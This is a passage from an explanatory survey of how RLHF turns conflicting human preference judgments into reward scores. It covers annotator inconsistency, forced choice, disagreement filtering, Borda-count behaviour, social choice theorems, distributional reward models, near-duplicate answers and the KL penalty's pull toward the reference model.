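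A stricter count found large contradictions in 11.6% of the 673. On the three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The wording may matter more than the researchers allow. Annotators as a group rated the version with the ignored alarms 15 points higher, perhaps because maximising power output sounds like an engineer's job. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

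To find out what explained the contradictions, the researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where a person had given different scores to identical answers from the same model. One annotator typed "Hello" three times, got "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed this as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would produce such scores. In total, they classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. In one of the constructed preferences, a person rated a non-committal reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54. Someone could fairly see that reply as balanced or as evasive.

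Forty-four cases are very few for a dataset with 68,371 rated answers, and the researchers acknowledge that the classification depends on their judgment. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes, but this means little because the type of content was one of their criteria. They also picked only contradictory ratings, so the percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all annotators' answers.

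Another possible explanation for the greeting's ratings is that participants were comparing it with other answers. At the start of a PRISM conversation, they saw up to four models' answers side by side, and the one they rated highest carried on the conversation. A person might rate "Hi there!" 10 beside a warmer greeting and 100 beside worse answers. Those would be real preferences about which model to talk to. None of the five features Ghafouri and colleagues coded for each case concerned the competing answers. Kirk and colleagues also warn that a slider adds noise to each person's ratings because it is more demanding than a simple choice.

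Most RLHF data consists of such simple choices, so the findings may not fully apply to it. Someone who rates an answer 87 one day and 54 the next could still prefer it to the alternative both times. Checking this would require having the same annotator make the same comparison twice, and few datasets include such repeats. Most comparisons in InstructGPT's records have only one judgment, so researchers can't use the records to distinguish an annotator who contradicts herself from two who disagree.

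### Keeping or removing inconsistent annotators

In PluriHarms, annotators who contradicted themselves more also rated content as less harmful on average. If contradictions were only random error, their average ratings should have been about the same as everyone else's. Ghafouri and colleagues measured each annotator's inconsistency by grouping the requests by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and comparing how much the ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful on the 100-point scale than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

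They then simulated panels of five annotators that decided by majority vote whether each request was harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the verdict on 18.6% of requests, but the counts in their appendix imply about 11%. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn from the consistent half reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts, and panels drawn from the inconsistent half reversed 11. The 18.6% figure seems to add the two together.

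Even 11% is a large effect for something a developer might describe as cleaning the data, though this filter removes half the annotators, not just a few careless ones. Ordinary data would probably show a smaller effect, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline requests, where verdicts change easily. Nearly two-thirds of the requests came from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. Some verdicts would change even if a developer removed half the annotators at random, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many.

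Li and colleagues' measure of inconsistency is also open to question. They built their requests to range from harmless to dangerous, so a careful annotator should give very different scores within a theme. Suppose two of five requests about self-harm come from someone trying to prevent it. An annotator who reacts to the topic gives all five a 90, while one who reads closely gives the two protective requests a 10 and the others a 90, for an average of 58. If the two annotators' ratings vary equally across the whole dataset, the first looks more consistent and stricter, but the second has done the better job. It is unclear how much of the 13-point difference comes from this effect.

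Whatever the cause, a developer has to decide how to handle these annotators, and part of that decision is factual. If someone clicked at random or had the slider backwards, the rating doesn't reflect their opinion, so the developer can remove it without judging whose opinions count. A developer can look for such cases by showing annotators some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

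Repeating items doesn't settle how to treat annotators who waver. Li and colleagues, for example, asked about a request for the objects most often recorded in self-harm incidents in the academic literature. An annotator who rates this request 30 on Monday and 70 on Tuesday may see good reasons on both sides. If the developer removes annotators like her, only people with settled views are counted, and in PluriHarms those people are stricter. If the developer keeps them, a view that someone might reverse tomorrow counts as much as one that someone else has held for years. Elections count undecided voters in full, but a hospital choosing between two readings of a scan would give more weight to a radiologist who reads it the same way twice.

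Like the agreement checks that Coyne discusses, dropping people who answer inconsistently suits a developer that wants to apply its own policy or settle a fact, but not one that claims the authority of the public, because it would treat the stricter half's answers as everyone's. An ordinary demographic check of the pool might not reveal this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and similar traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer could remove half the annotators, keep roughly the same demographic mix, and still end up with a stricter model.

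Ghafouri and colleagues discuss several objections to their position, including that contradictory answers average out in a large dataset. This is partly true. Suppose 80% of attentive annotators prefer answer A, but 30% of all annotators click at random. A's share falls to 71%, and the gap between the Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 1.4 to 0.9, but A still wins. Errors that lean one way, however, can reverse the result. If 60% of attentive annotators prefer the shorter answer, but 30% of all annotators always click the longer one, the longer answer wins with 58%.

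Another objection is that the annotators weren't paying attention, so better screening would fix the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and type of content. A better statistical model could perhaps estimate each annotator's reliability, but they argue that an empty answer and one that depends on wording need different treatment, not just different amounts of noise. That is a fair point, though a model that gave both less weight might work well enough in practice. They concede that nobody has yet shown that filtering by consistency produces a better reward model. They also accept that human feedback may become less important as developers rely more on tasks with checkable answers, although they expect it to remain central to safety training.

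### Two good answers, one click

An attentive, consistent annotator can still have no preference between two answers because both are fine. Many comparison tasks make her choose anyway, and her click then looks the same as that of someone who thought one answer was good and the other was bad.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people in Malaysia to judge answers to 107 prompts about local issues, such as the use of Malay in private companies. Each prompt had three answers, and three people judged whether each answer was acceptable. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three people. A rule that keeps only one answer per prompt would have discarded an answer with majority support each time. The researchers illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation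 of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

Keeping one winner also exaggerated the differences between the answers. The answer in position A won on 57 prompts and the one in position C on 14, but A had majority support on 79 prompts and C on 73. Some of A's lead may come from another default, the rule for breaking ties. Two or more answers tied for first place on 44 prompts, and a rule that favours the first answer on the list would help A.

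Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each answer had independently had a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one majority-supported answer. The observed 79% therefore doesn't show that people held several well-defined points of view, although some of their written explanations suggest it. A majority was also easy to reach, since it took only two votes out of three. When Chua and colleagues required all three participants to accept an answer, 21.5% of prompts had more than one accepted answer.

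Even so, participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of their judgments, which a forced choice would have hidden. Chua and colleagues argue that forced choice can create the appearance of the agreement that RLHF assumes, because every comparison produces a winner. When an annotator has no preference, something else determines her choice, perhaps the order of the answers or their length. A developer can cancel out the effect of order by shuffling the answers, but shuffling doesn't remove the effect of length.

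Forcing annotators to choose between two answers has some advantages. Annotators who can click "both are fine" may do so to save effort, which would hide small but useful differences in quality, such as one explanation being slightly clearer than another. Someone can also accept two answers and still like one better. The case for forcing a choice is weakest when the answers differ in outlook rather than quality. A developer who doesn't offer "both" in those cases has decided that learning which answer people lean towards matters more than learning that they would accept either.

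### Discarding what people disagree about

Some developers go further and remove any item on which annotators disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues describe removing such items, or giving them less weight, as current practice. This is sometimes quality control, but it also changes the apparent balance of opinion on the remaining items.

Suppose three randomly chosen people judge each comparison and the developer keeps only those on which all three agree. If the public splits 95–5 on some kind of question, the developer keeps 86% of the comparisons. If it splits 60–40, the developer keeps only 28%, so the training data contains much less about contested questions. The majority view wins 77% of the contested comparisons that remain, because all three judges are much more likely to come from the larger group than from the smaller one. The labels would look unusually clean, but a reward model trained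 on them would learn a gap three times as large as the one in public opinion.

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, and clearly reports which samples the team removed. The annotators were three computer science PhD students, all co-authors of the paper. The team first discarded 23% of the samples because the criterion for judging them was too vague or too specific, then another 15% because the annotators couldn't agree on which answer was better.

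Jin and colleagues have better reasons than most. Each comparison came with a written criterion, so the annotators judged which answer met it, not which they liked. They argue that this leaves less room for differences of culture or taste. When three people disagree about whether a picture matches a description, most likely the picture is unclear or someone made a mistake. But criteria can also be open to interpretation, and three computer science students may agree on a reading that other people would dispute.

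This filter limits what Jin and colleagues' test can measure. The 3,725 comparisons that remain are ones on which three similar people agreed, so a high score on them doesn't show how a reward model handles cases where people differ. The filter didn't teach any model to ignore a minority, because Jin and colleagues applied it to a test and not to training data.

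## How conflicting judgments become one score

A developer who keeps the comparisons on which annotators disagree must still give each answer one score. The usual method is to fit the Bradley–Terry model to everyone's pooled choices, which in effect applies a voting rule.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when hidden context makes judgments differ, the standard method ranks answers by Borda count. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions she was following. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over its rivals.

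The rule takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century Frenchman who defended a version of it for elections. In his version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, each voter ranks the candidates, and if there are three, the first gets three points, the second two and the third one. Both versions produce the same order, because a candidate's points depend only on how many rivals each voter ranks below that candidate.

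### Why scores follow average win rates

Fitting is complete when no small change to the scores would lower the average penalty. That happens when, for each answer $a$,

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_c)}}=\sum_{c\neq a}P(a\succ c)$$

The left side adds up the model's predicted chances of $a$ beating each rival $c$, and the right side adds up the shares of annotators who preferred $a$ to each $c$. The fitted model therefore gets every answer's average win rate right, although it can be wrong about particular pairs.

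If one answer's score is no higher than another's, the model predicts that it does no better against any third answer and wins at most half the time when the two meet. Its predicted average win rate is then no higher than the other's, and by the equation, neither is its actual average. So the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their average win rates.

With 100 annotators, an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues' proofs looks like this:

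| Annotators | Value of A to each | Value of B | Value of C | Their ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 3 | 2 | A, B, C |
| 30 | 0 | 3 | 2 | B, C, A |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by the same margin, while B beats C by 90 to 10. The average win rates are 60% for A, 65% for B and 25% for C. The fitted scores are about 1.03, 1.17 and 0, so training pushes the language model towards B. B scores highest because nearly everyone prefers it to C, even though 60 annotators put A first and A has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C). The fitted scores also imply that A loses to B 54% of the time, when A actually wins 60% of those comparisons.

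The theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often, that the developer has unlimited data, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. Real projects don't fully meet these conditions, so their reward models follow the Borda count only approximately. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves a matching result for direct preference optimization (DPO), the most widely used method that trains on the pairs directly, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

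### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers, most of whom come from high-income families, which answers they find helpful. Some comparisons set information about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, against other content. Suppose the two kinds of answer have these values:

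| Students | Share of customers | Aid information | Other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Low-income | 20% | 10 | 0 |

Aid information is worth 2.0 on average, and other content is worth 0.8. But 80 of every 100 comparisons favour the other content, so it scores about 1.4 points higher and the chatbot learns to leave out the grants. Each low-income student loses ten times as much from this as each high-income student gains.

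The developer might instead want to protect whichever group does worst. With these numbers, that rule produces a tie, because each answer leaves one group with nothing. A common tie-break is to compare what the other group gets under each answer. That is 10 for aid information and 1 for other content, so aid information wins. Aid information also wins if "worst" refers to the students' lives as a whole, since the low-income students start with less.

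### What comparisons leave out

The comparisons would split 80 to 20 no matter how much the low-income students gained. If aid information were worth 3 to them instead of 10, its average value would be 0.6, and other content would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't always show which of two answers is better on average. In their example, one answer is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half the people value the other answer at 3 and half at −1. In a second population, half value it at 1 and half at −3. Its average value is 1 in the first population and −1 in the second, but both populations split 50–50, so no method that uses only the comparisons can be right about both, even with unlimited data.

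The company could collect the missing facts, such as how many students who hear about the grants apply for them. It would still have to make a value judgment about whether a large gain for a few people outweighs a small loss for many.

The company could also ask students to rate how much each answer is worth to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to such ratings by least squares, the ordinary method for fitting a line to data, gives each answer its average rating. This only works if a 10 means the same thing to every student, and it gives more influence to students who exaggerate.

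Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which comparisons rank answers by average value. Each person's value for an answer can be written as the average value plus a personal deviation. The condition is that the deviations are independent from one answer to the next, follow the same distribution for every answer, and have some spread around zero, as ordinary bell-shaped noise does. An answer with a higher average then beats one with a lower average more than half the time, and does at least as well as the lower one against any other answer.

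When people judge which of two summaries is clearer, their careless slips might come close to meeting this condition. The college example doesn't meet it, because students differ much more about aid information than about other content, and those who gain most from aid information gain least from the other content.

One argument for deliberately choosing the Borda count is that it limits the influence of people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in people's own rankings, so a person's favourite answer gets the same credit whether they love it or only just prefer it. If the 20% who valued an answer at 10 were people who enjoyed abusive jokes, average valuations would favour them just as they favoured the low-income students.

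People can still change a Borda count by misstating their order of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 15 voters and four options, in which option z leads option x 52 points to 51. One voter prefers x to z but ranks another option first. If that voter moves x to the top and z to the bottom, x wins 52 to 51. A contractor paid by the task has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users rating a chatbot's answers might have more.

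### May's case for majority rule

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved a theorem that comes close to showing that one way of combining votes is neutral. May considered votes between two options and set four conditions:

- The rule gives a result for every possible set of votes.
- It ignores who cast which vote (anonymity).
- If everyone switches sides, the result switches too (neutrality).
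- Gaining votes never hurts an option, and one changed vote is enough to break a tie (positive responsiveness).

Majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. To see why, suppose the votes are evenly split. If everyone switches sides, the totals stay the same, so anonymity requires the same result. Neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. If votes then shift towards one side, that side must win, and further shifts in the same direction can't change the result.

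On a single pair of answers, the standard reward model follows majority rule, giving the higher score to the answer most annotators prefer (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026, *Differential Voting*). If every prompt had only two possible answers, developers could therefore say that their method treats all votes and all answers alike, and that every other rule breaks at least one of May's conditions.

Majority rule counts votes equally even when some voters have more at stake than others. The college example has only two options, and majority rule picks the one with less total benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, who showed that total benefit is highest when each vote is weighted in proportion to what the voter stands to gain or lose. With weights of 1 and 10, aid information would win by 200 to 80. Such weights violate May's anonymity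 condition, and they can't be determined from the votes alone.

The larger problem is that May's theorem covers only two options, while a chatbot can answer most prompts in countless ways. May thought one could build a group's preferences over larger sets from its preferences on each pair. The economist Kenneth Arrow replied that this works only if the pairwise results fit into a single order (quoted in Hansen, 2009, *Kenneth O. May*). But if a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A, so no single order fits.

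Arrow added that with more than two options, many rules meet May's conditions, including the Borda count and plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins. Both are anonymous and neutral, but for the 100 annotators in the first table, plurality voting picks A and the Borda count picks B. A rule that protects the worst-off person would pick C, the only answer worth at least 2 to everyone.

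Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and not always follow the same person's preferences.

Theorists can still single out one rule by changing the list of conditions. Dasgupta and Maskin show that a longer list, including the condition that people can't gain by voting insincerely, singles out majority rule wherever any rule can satisfy the list. Other lists single out the Borda count. A developer who relies on one of these theorems therefore has to defend its conditions.

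### Choosing the rule through the penalty

An and colleagues propose that developers choose the voting rule deliberately, by changing the penalty that training minimises. The standard penalty grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in the option the annotator rejected. One of their alternatives is the probability the model gave to that option, which can't exceed 1. As the developer makes the model's predictions sharper, the sum of these penalties approaches the number of votes that the model's ranking contradicts.

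Kemeny's rule, another voting method, chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. For the 100 annotators in the first table, the order A, B, C contradicts 90 votes (40 + 40 + 10), and the Borda order B, A, C contradicts 110. Switching the penalty would therefore put A first with no new data.

An and colleagues also offer a penalty meant to follow Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals each option beats and ignores the margins. The proof for this penalty is less convincing. It shows that the penalty gets the direction of any single contest right, and that counting wins from the learned scores reproduces the learned ranking, which is true of any scores. If the developer makes the penalty ignore margins completely, its total over all the votes is again the number of votes the ranking contradicts, and minimizing that number is Kemeny's rule. The two rules often pick the same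 winner, because both put first any option that beats every other head to head, known as a Condorcet winner.

In simulations with five to nine options, the standard penalty often failed to rank the Condorcet winner first, while the Kemeny penalty always did. But the simulations used one adjustable score per option and no language model. The Kemeny penalty also levels off when the model is confidently wrong, so training would correct its worst mistakes the least. These penalties might not work as well in a large network.

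### Whether RLHF already meets the voting criteria

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend the standard method in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They argue that RLHF works so well in practice, despite failing many of the tests that social choice theorists use, because developers usually pay only one annotator to judge each comparison. The recorded win rate for any pair is then either 0% or 100%, so an answer's Borda count depends only on how many rivals it beats, and ranking by Borda count is the same as ranking by Copeland's rule. If one answer wins all its recorded comparisons, the standard method puts it first.

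The proof is sound, but it applies to the answer that wins in the recorded comparisons, which may not be the one that wins among all the annotators. Suppose a developer draws one of the 100 annotators at random for each of the three comparisons. A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, and so does B, even though a majority prefers A to B. C wins both of its comparisons 4% of the time, and the rest of the time the results form a cycle. If one randomly drawn annotator ranks all three answers, as the contractors did for InstructGPT, A comes first 60% of the time, but the result reflects only that annotator's preferences.

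The argument also treats each prompt separately, but a reward model learns from all of them together. If many students ask, in slightly different words, how to pay for college, different annotators will judge the answers. A network that treats those prompts as similar will in effect pool the annotators' judgments, so the Borda result may apply again.

Xiao and colleagues concede that standard RLHF still fails two other tests under their assumption. The first requires an answer to come first if more than half the annotators rank it first. The second requires an answer to rank above another if every recorded comparison between them favours it. They call the method's success on the remaining tests "largely incidental", a side effect of labelling costs. They suggest that developers who can afford several annotators per comparison take a majority vote on each pair and train on the results. They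 prove that this passes all four tests when every annotator has a complete ranking.

Their method would pick A for the 100 annotators. It would still leave out the aid information, because none of the four tests depends on how much anyone gains. It also treats a 51–49 majority the same as a 99–1 majority, so the reward model learns nothing about how divided people were.

### Average benefit and protecting a group

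Shirali and colleagues think a model that has to serve everyone should aim for the highest average benefit across types of user. They illustrate what the Borda count does instead with three equal groups of people who want a text summarised:

| Group | Short summary | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |

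Short and long summaries are each worth 1.33 on average, and medium ones are worth 1. If each group's choices follow its own Bradley–Terry model, the medium summary has the highest Borda count, though it beats each of the others by only 50.3% to 49.7%. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". But a rule that protects the worst-off group would also choose the medium summary, because only that summary has some value for every group. Whether the result is mediocre or a fair compromise depends on the developer's goal.

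The researchers found a similar pattern in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning valued each reply. The Borda count put "not too likely" first, although each group ranked it second or third. Averaging the estimated values put "not at all likely" first. The two rules can therefore pick different winners on realistic distributions of opinion. The survey is weaker evidence about chatbots, because respondents were saying what they might buy themselves, not choosing an answer for everyone.

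To protect small groups, a developer can use group-protective training, which fits a separate reward model for each group and then trains the language model to raise the lowest group's score. Shirali and colleagues object that the result depends on the absolute level of each group's values, which comparisons don't reveal. Suppose we add 5 to both of the low-income students' values in the college example. Their choices stay the same, and so does the order of the averages. But the lowest score for aid information is now the high-income students' 0, while other content gives every group at least 1, so the protective rule switches to other content. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores avoids this problem.

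Shirali and colleagues prove that a rule protecting the worst-off needs further information, such as how well off each group already is. The proof doesn't show that such protection is a mistake, and they accept that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. The developer also has to decide which groups to protect. A rule that would protect low-income students if people were grouped by income could protect people who enjoy abusive jokes if they were grouped by taste.

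Shirali and colleagues prove that a developer also can't learn average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone, even when people choose with some randomness. If the dataset links pairs of judgments made by the same person, the developer can estimate how much people differ and partly correct for it. If every type of user judges every pair of responses, DPO can learn the average exactly, but with more than three types it can do so only by discarding all the pairs on which the types disagree. To use those pairs, the developer can fit a reward model for each type and average the models' scores.

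In a simulation with three types of user who cared about length, the method that uses only unanimous pairs produced a reward model that agreed with the true average in 93.9% of cases, compared with 89.6% for the standard method. The gain is modest, and the researchers knew exactly what each type of user wanted.

With real people, the method has to infer how much they care from how consistently they choose. In Shirali and colleagues' model, a student who values one answer 10 units above the other picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices, while a student with a difference of 5 does so about once in 150. Telling these students apart would take hundreds of repeated judgments. The method also assumes that consistency means the same thing in everyone, so an annotator who wavers because she sees good reasons on both sides would count as not caring much.

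### Scores that show disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal is to have the reward model report disagreement instead of hiding it. Their distributional reward models give each answer a range of possible scores. In the simpler version, the model produces an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each answer, and predicts choices with

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

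where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A wide spread pulls the prediction towards 50%, so the model can account for divided opinion without moving the two averages together.

The spreads also provide a measure of hidden context for a whole dataset. This measure, $r^2$, is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' averages. The rest comes from disagreement about the same answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the measure on comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic, in which annotators judged either which answer was more helpful or which was more harmful. Models trained on a single question had an $r^2$ of 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness. When the researchers trained a model on both sets without indicating which question the annotators had answered, $r^2$ fell to 0.53.

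The drop is large partly because the researchers made the hidden context stronger. In the original data, the prompts revealed which question was being asked, since most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data using the opposite question. The result shows that the method can detect a strong conflict between two standards, but it doesn't show how much hidden context an ordinary dataset contains. $r^2$ also depends on the type of model. A second version, which spreads its prediction over ten possible scores, gave 0.63 and 0.53 for the separate sets and 0.41 for the pooled one.

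The researchers then used the spreads to make reward models more cautious. They collected jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The standard model trained on the pooled data did so 25% of the time. The ten-score version did so 32% of the time when the researchers judged each answer by its average score, but only 13% when they used the bottom 1% of its range. The ten-score version's accuracy at recognising helpful answers to harmless prompts stayed at 66%, two points below the standard model's.

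This kind of caution penalises any answer that people disagree about, whatever the reason. Suppose a distributional model had somehow learned the true values in the college example. Aid information would have an average of 2 and a spread of 4, and other content an average of 0.8 and a spread of 0.4. At the 1st percentile of a bell curve, aid information scores −7.3 and other content −0.1, so a cautious developer would leave out the aid information even though its average is higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers examine answers with wide spreads themselves, which would give them a chance to notice when people disagree because only some of them need the information.

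## Which answers are compared and where the model starts

Annotators can only judge the answers they see. In RLHF, a language model usually writes those answers, and it is often the model the developer is about to train. Its tendencies affect the result twice, because they determine which answers people compare and because a penalty later keeps the trained model close to where it started.

### How an extra answer can change the winner

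Suppose a chatbot can answer a prompt in two ways, A and B, and 60% of annotators prefer A. The developer then adds C, which is B with a spelling mistake. Everyone notices the mistake, but the annotators who prefer B to A still prefer C to A.

| Annotators | Their ranking |
|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C |
| 40% | B, C, A |

When people compare only A and B, A wins 60 to 40. When C is added, A beats both B and C 60 to 40, so its average win rate stays at 60%. B still loses to A but beats C every time, which raises its average from 40% to 70%. The standard reward model ranks answers by average win rate (the Borda count), so B now scores highest, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses a similar example to show that RLHF breaks one of Arrow's conditions, that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those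 two.

The reversal happens only if people reliably notice the mistake. If they chose between B and C at random, B's average would be 45%. B overtakes A only when more than 80% of annotators prefer B to C.

Copies that nobody can tell apart can also change the winner, provided there are at least three different answers to begin with. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a method robust to approximate clones if a near-duplicate gets almost the same score as the original and barely moves any other score. They prove that the standard method is not robust in this sense, and they illustrate the problem with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and then played three types of annotator:

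| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

One dataset contained 1,000 comparisons between descriptions on these topics. A second dataset of the same size added a fourth topic, restaurants, which is nearly identical to food. Reward models trained on the first dataset gave romance the highest average score, while those trained on the second gave it to art.

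Assume that annotators always follow their tastes. Romance beats art 70 to 30, art beats food 70 to 30, and food beats romance 60 to 40, so romance has the highest average win rate, at 55%, against 50% for art. Adding restaurants gives art and romance a second comparison with a food-like description, which art usually wins and romance usually loses. Art's average rises to 57% and romance's falls to 50%, so the extra descriptions of food put art ahead of romance.

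Procaccia and colleagues say their case study doesn't show how common the problem is. A model asked simply to describe Paris would probably mix the topics, and real annotators may not divide so neatly.

### Discounting near-copies

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble many others. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer, and each comparison is weighted by the product of its two answers' weights. Food and restaurants then split roughly the weight that food had alone. With this weighting, adding restaurants in the Paris experiment barely changed the scores, and romance still ranked first.

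They prove that the reweighted method is robust if people's valuations change gradually across the space, which means annotators choose almost at random between near-copies. The spelling mistake breaks this assumption. If A has half the weight and B and C have a quarter each, B still leads A by 57.5% to 55% (counting each answer as tied with itself). A regains the lead only when C's weight falls below a fifth.

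A developer also has to decide which answers count as similar. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the guarantee holds only for a chosen measure of distance and a chosen space of possible answers. Two replies to a bereaved person might have almost the same wording, but only one mentions God. A measure based on wording would treat them as nearly identical, though the mention of God would matter most to some readers. Weighting answers by the empty space around them can also favour an answer just because it is unusual.

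Leaving the comparisons unweighted can be reasonable. If annotators see answers as often as the model writes them, an answer's average win rate estimates how often it would improve on what users get now. But the score then depends on which answers the model already tends to write.

### Answers nobody gets to choose

Reweighting can't promote an answer that was never among those compared. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people in five countries and found very different values within each. They gave the same everyday prompts to 21 language models. In English, all 21 leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression, and their answers matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. A model based on GPT-4o classified the answers, with 80–91% accuracy on examples the researchers had labelled.

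Developers usually produce the answers for a comparison by sampling independently from a model several times. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers this way, at least one leaned towards religion or tradition for only 15% of prompts, and at least one stressed economic and physical security for 30%. An annotator who wanted a condolence message to draw on her faith would usually have had no such answer to choose. Sampling more randomly didn't reliably help.

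Asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. Standard training methods also learned people's preferences much better from these sets than from answers sampled from all 21 models. The instruction doesn't specify which values to represent, so a developer who cares about a particular difference still has to check that the answers include it.

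### The pull of the reference model

Once the reward model can score answers, the developer trains the language model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for departing from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the trained model gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the probability that the reference model does. Training tries to maximise

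$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;k\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when each answer has the same probability under both models. The weight $k$ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

At the maximum, $r(y)-k\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ must be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving a little probability from an answer with a low value to one with a high value would improve the total. It follows that

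$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/k}}{\sum_{z}\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/k}}$$

Each answer's probability is therefore proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/k}$. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, and the second answer's reward is higher by 1, meaning about 73% of annotators preferred it. With $k=1$, the second answer's weight grows from 0.1 to 0.27 while the first's stays at 0.9, so the trained model gives the second answer 0.27/1.17, or about 23% of the time. To be given half the time, the second answer would need a reward 2.2 higher than the first's, meaning 90% of annotators preferred it.

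| Penalty weight $k$ | How often the model gives the second answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94% |
| No penalty | 100% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty passes on the reference model's bias even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. With $k=1$, the trained model would match the annotators, giving the second answer 73% of the time, only if the reference model were evenly split between the two answers. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero however much people like it.

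The penalty thus keeps the trained model close to what the reference model has already learned. Most of that comes from pretraining, although many developers also train the reference model on example answers first.

Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided reference models are by having Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, write pairs of answers to the same prompts. The model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length explains much of this. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of the small pieces of text that make it up, so if each piece has a probability of one half, an answer that is ten pieces longer is about a thousand times less likely. A lopsided split between two particular texts is therefore weak evidence of a lopsided split between two kinds of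 answer. A model could give polite and blunt replies equally often overall and still assign any particular long reply a much lower probability than a short one.

### Why developers keep the penalty

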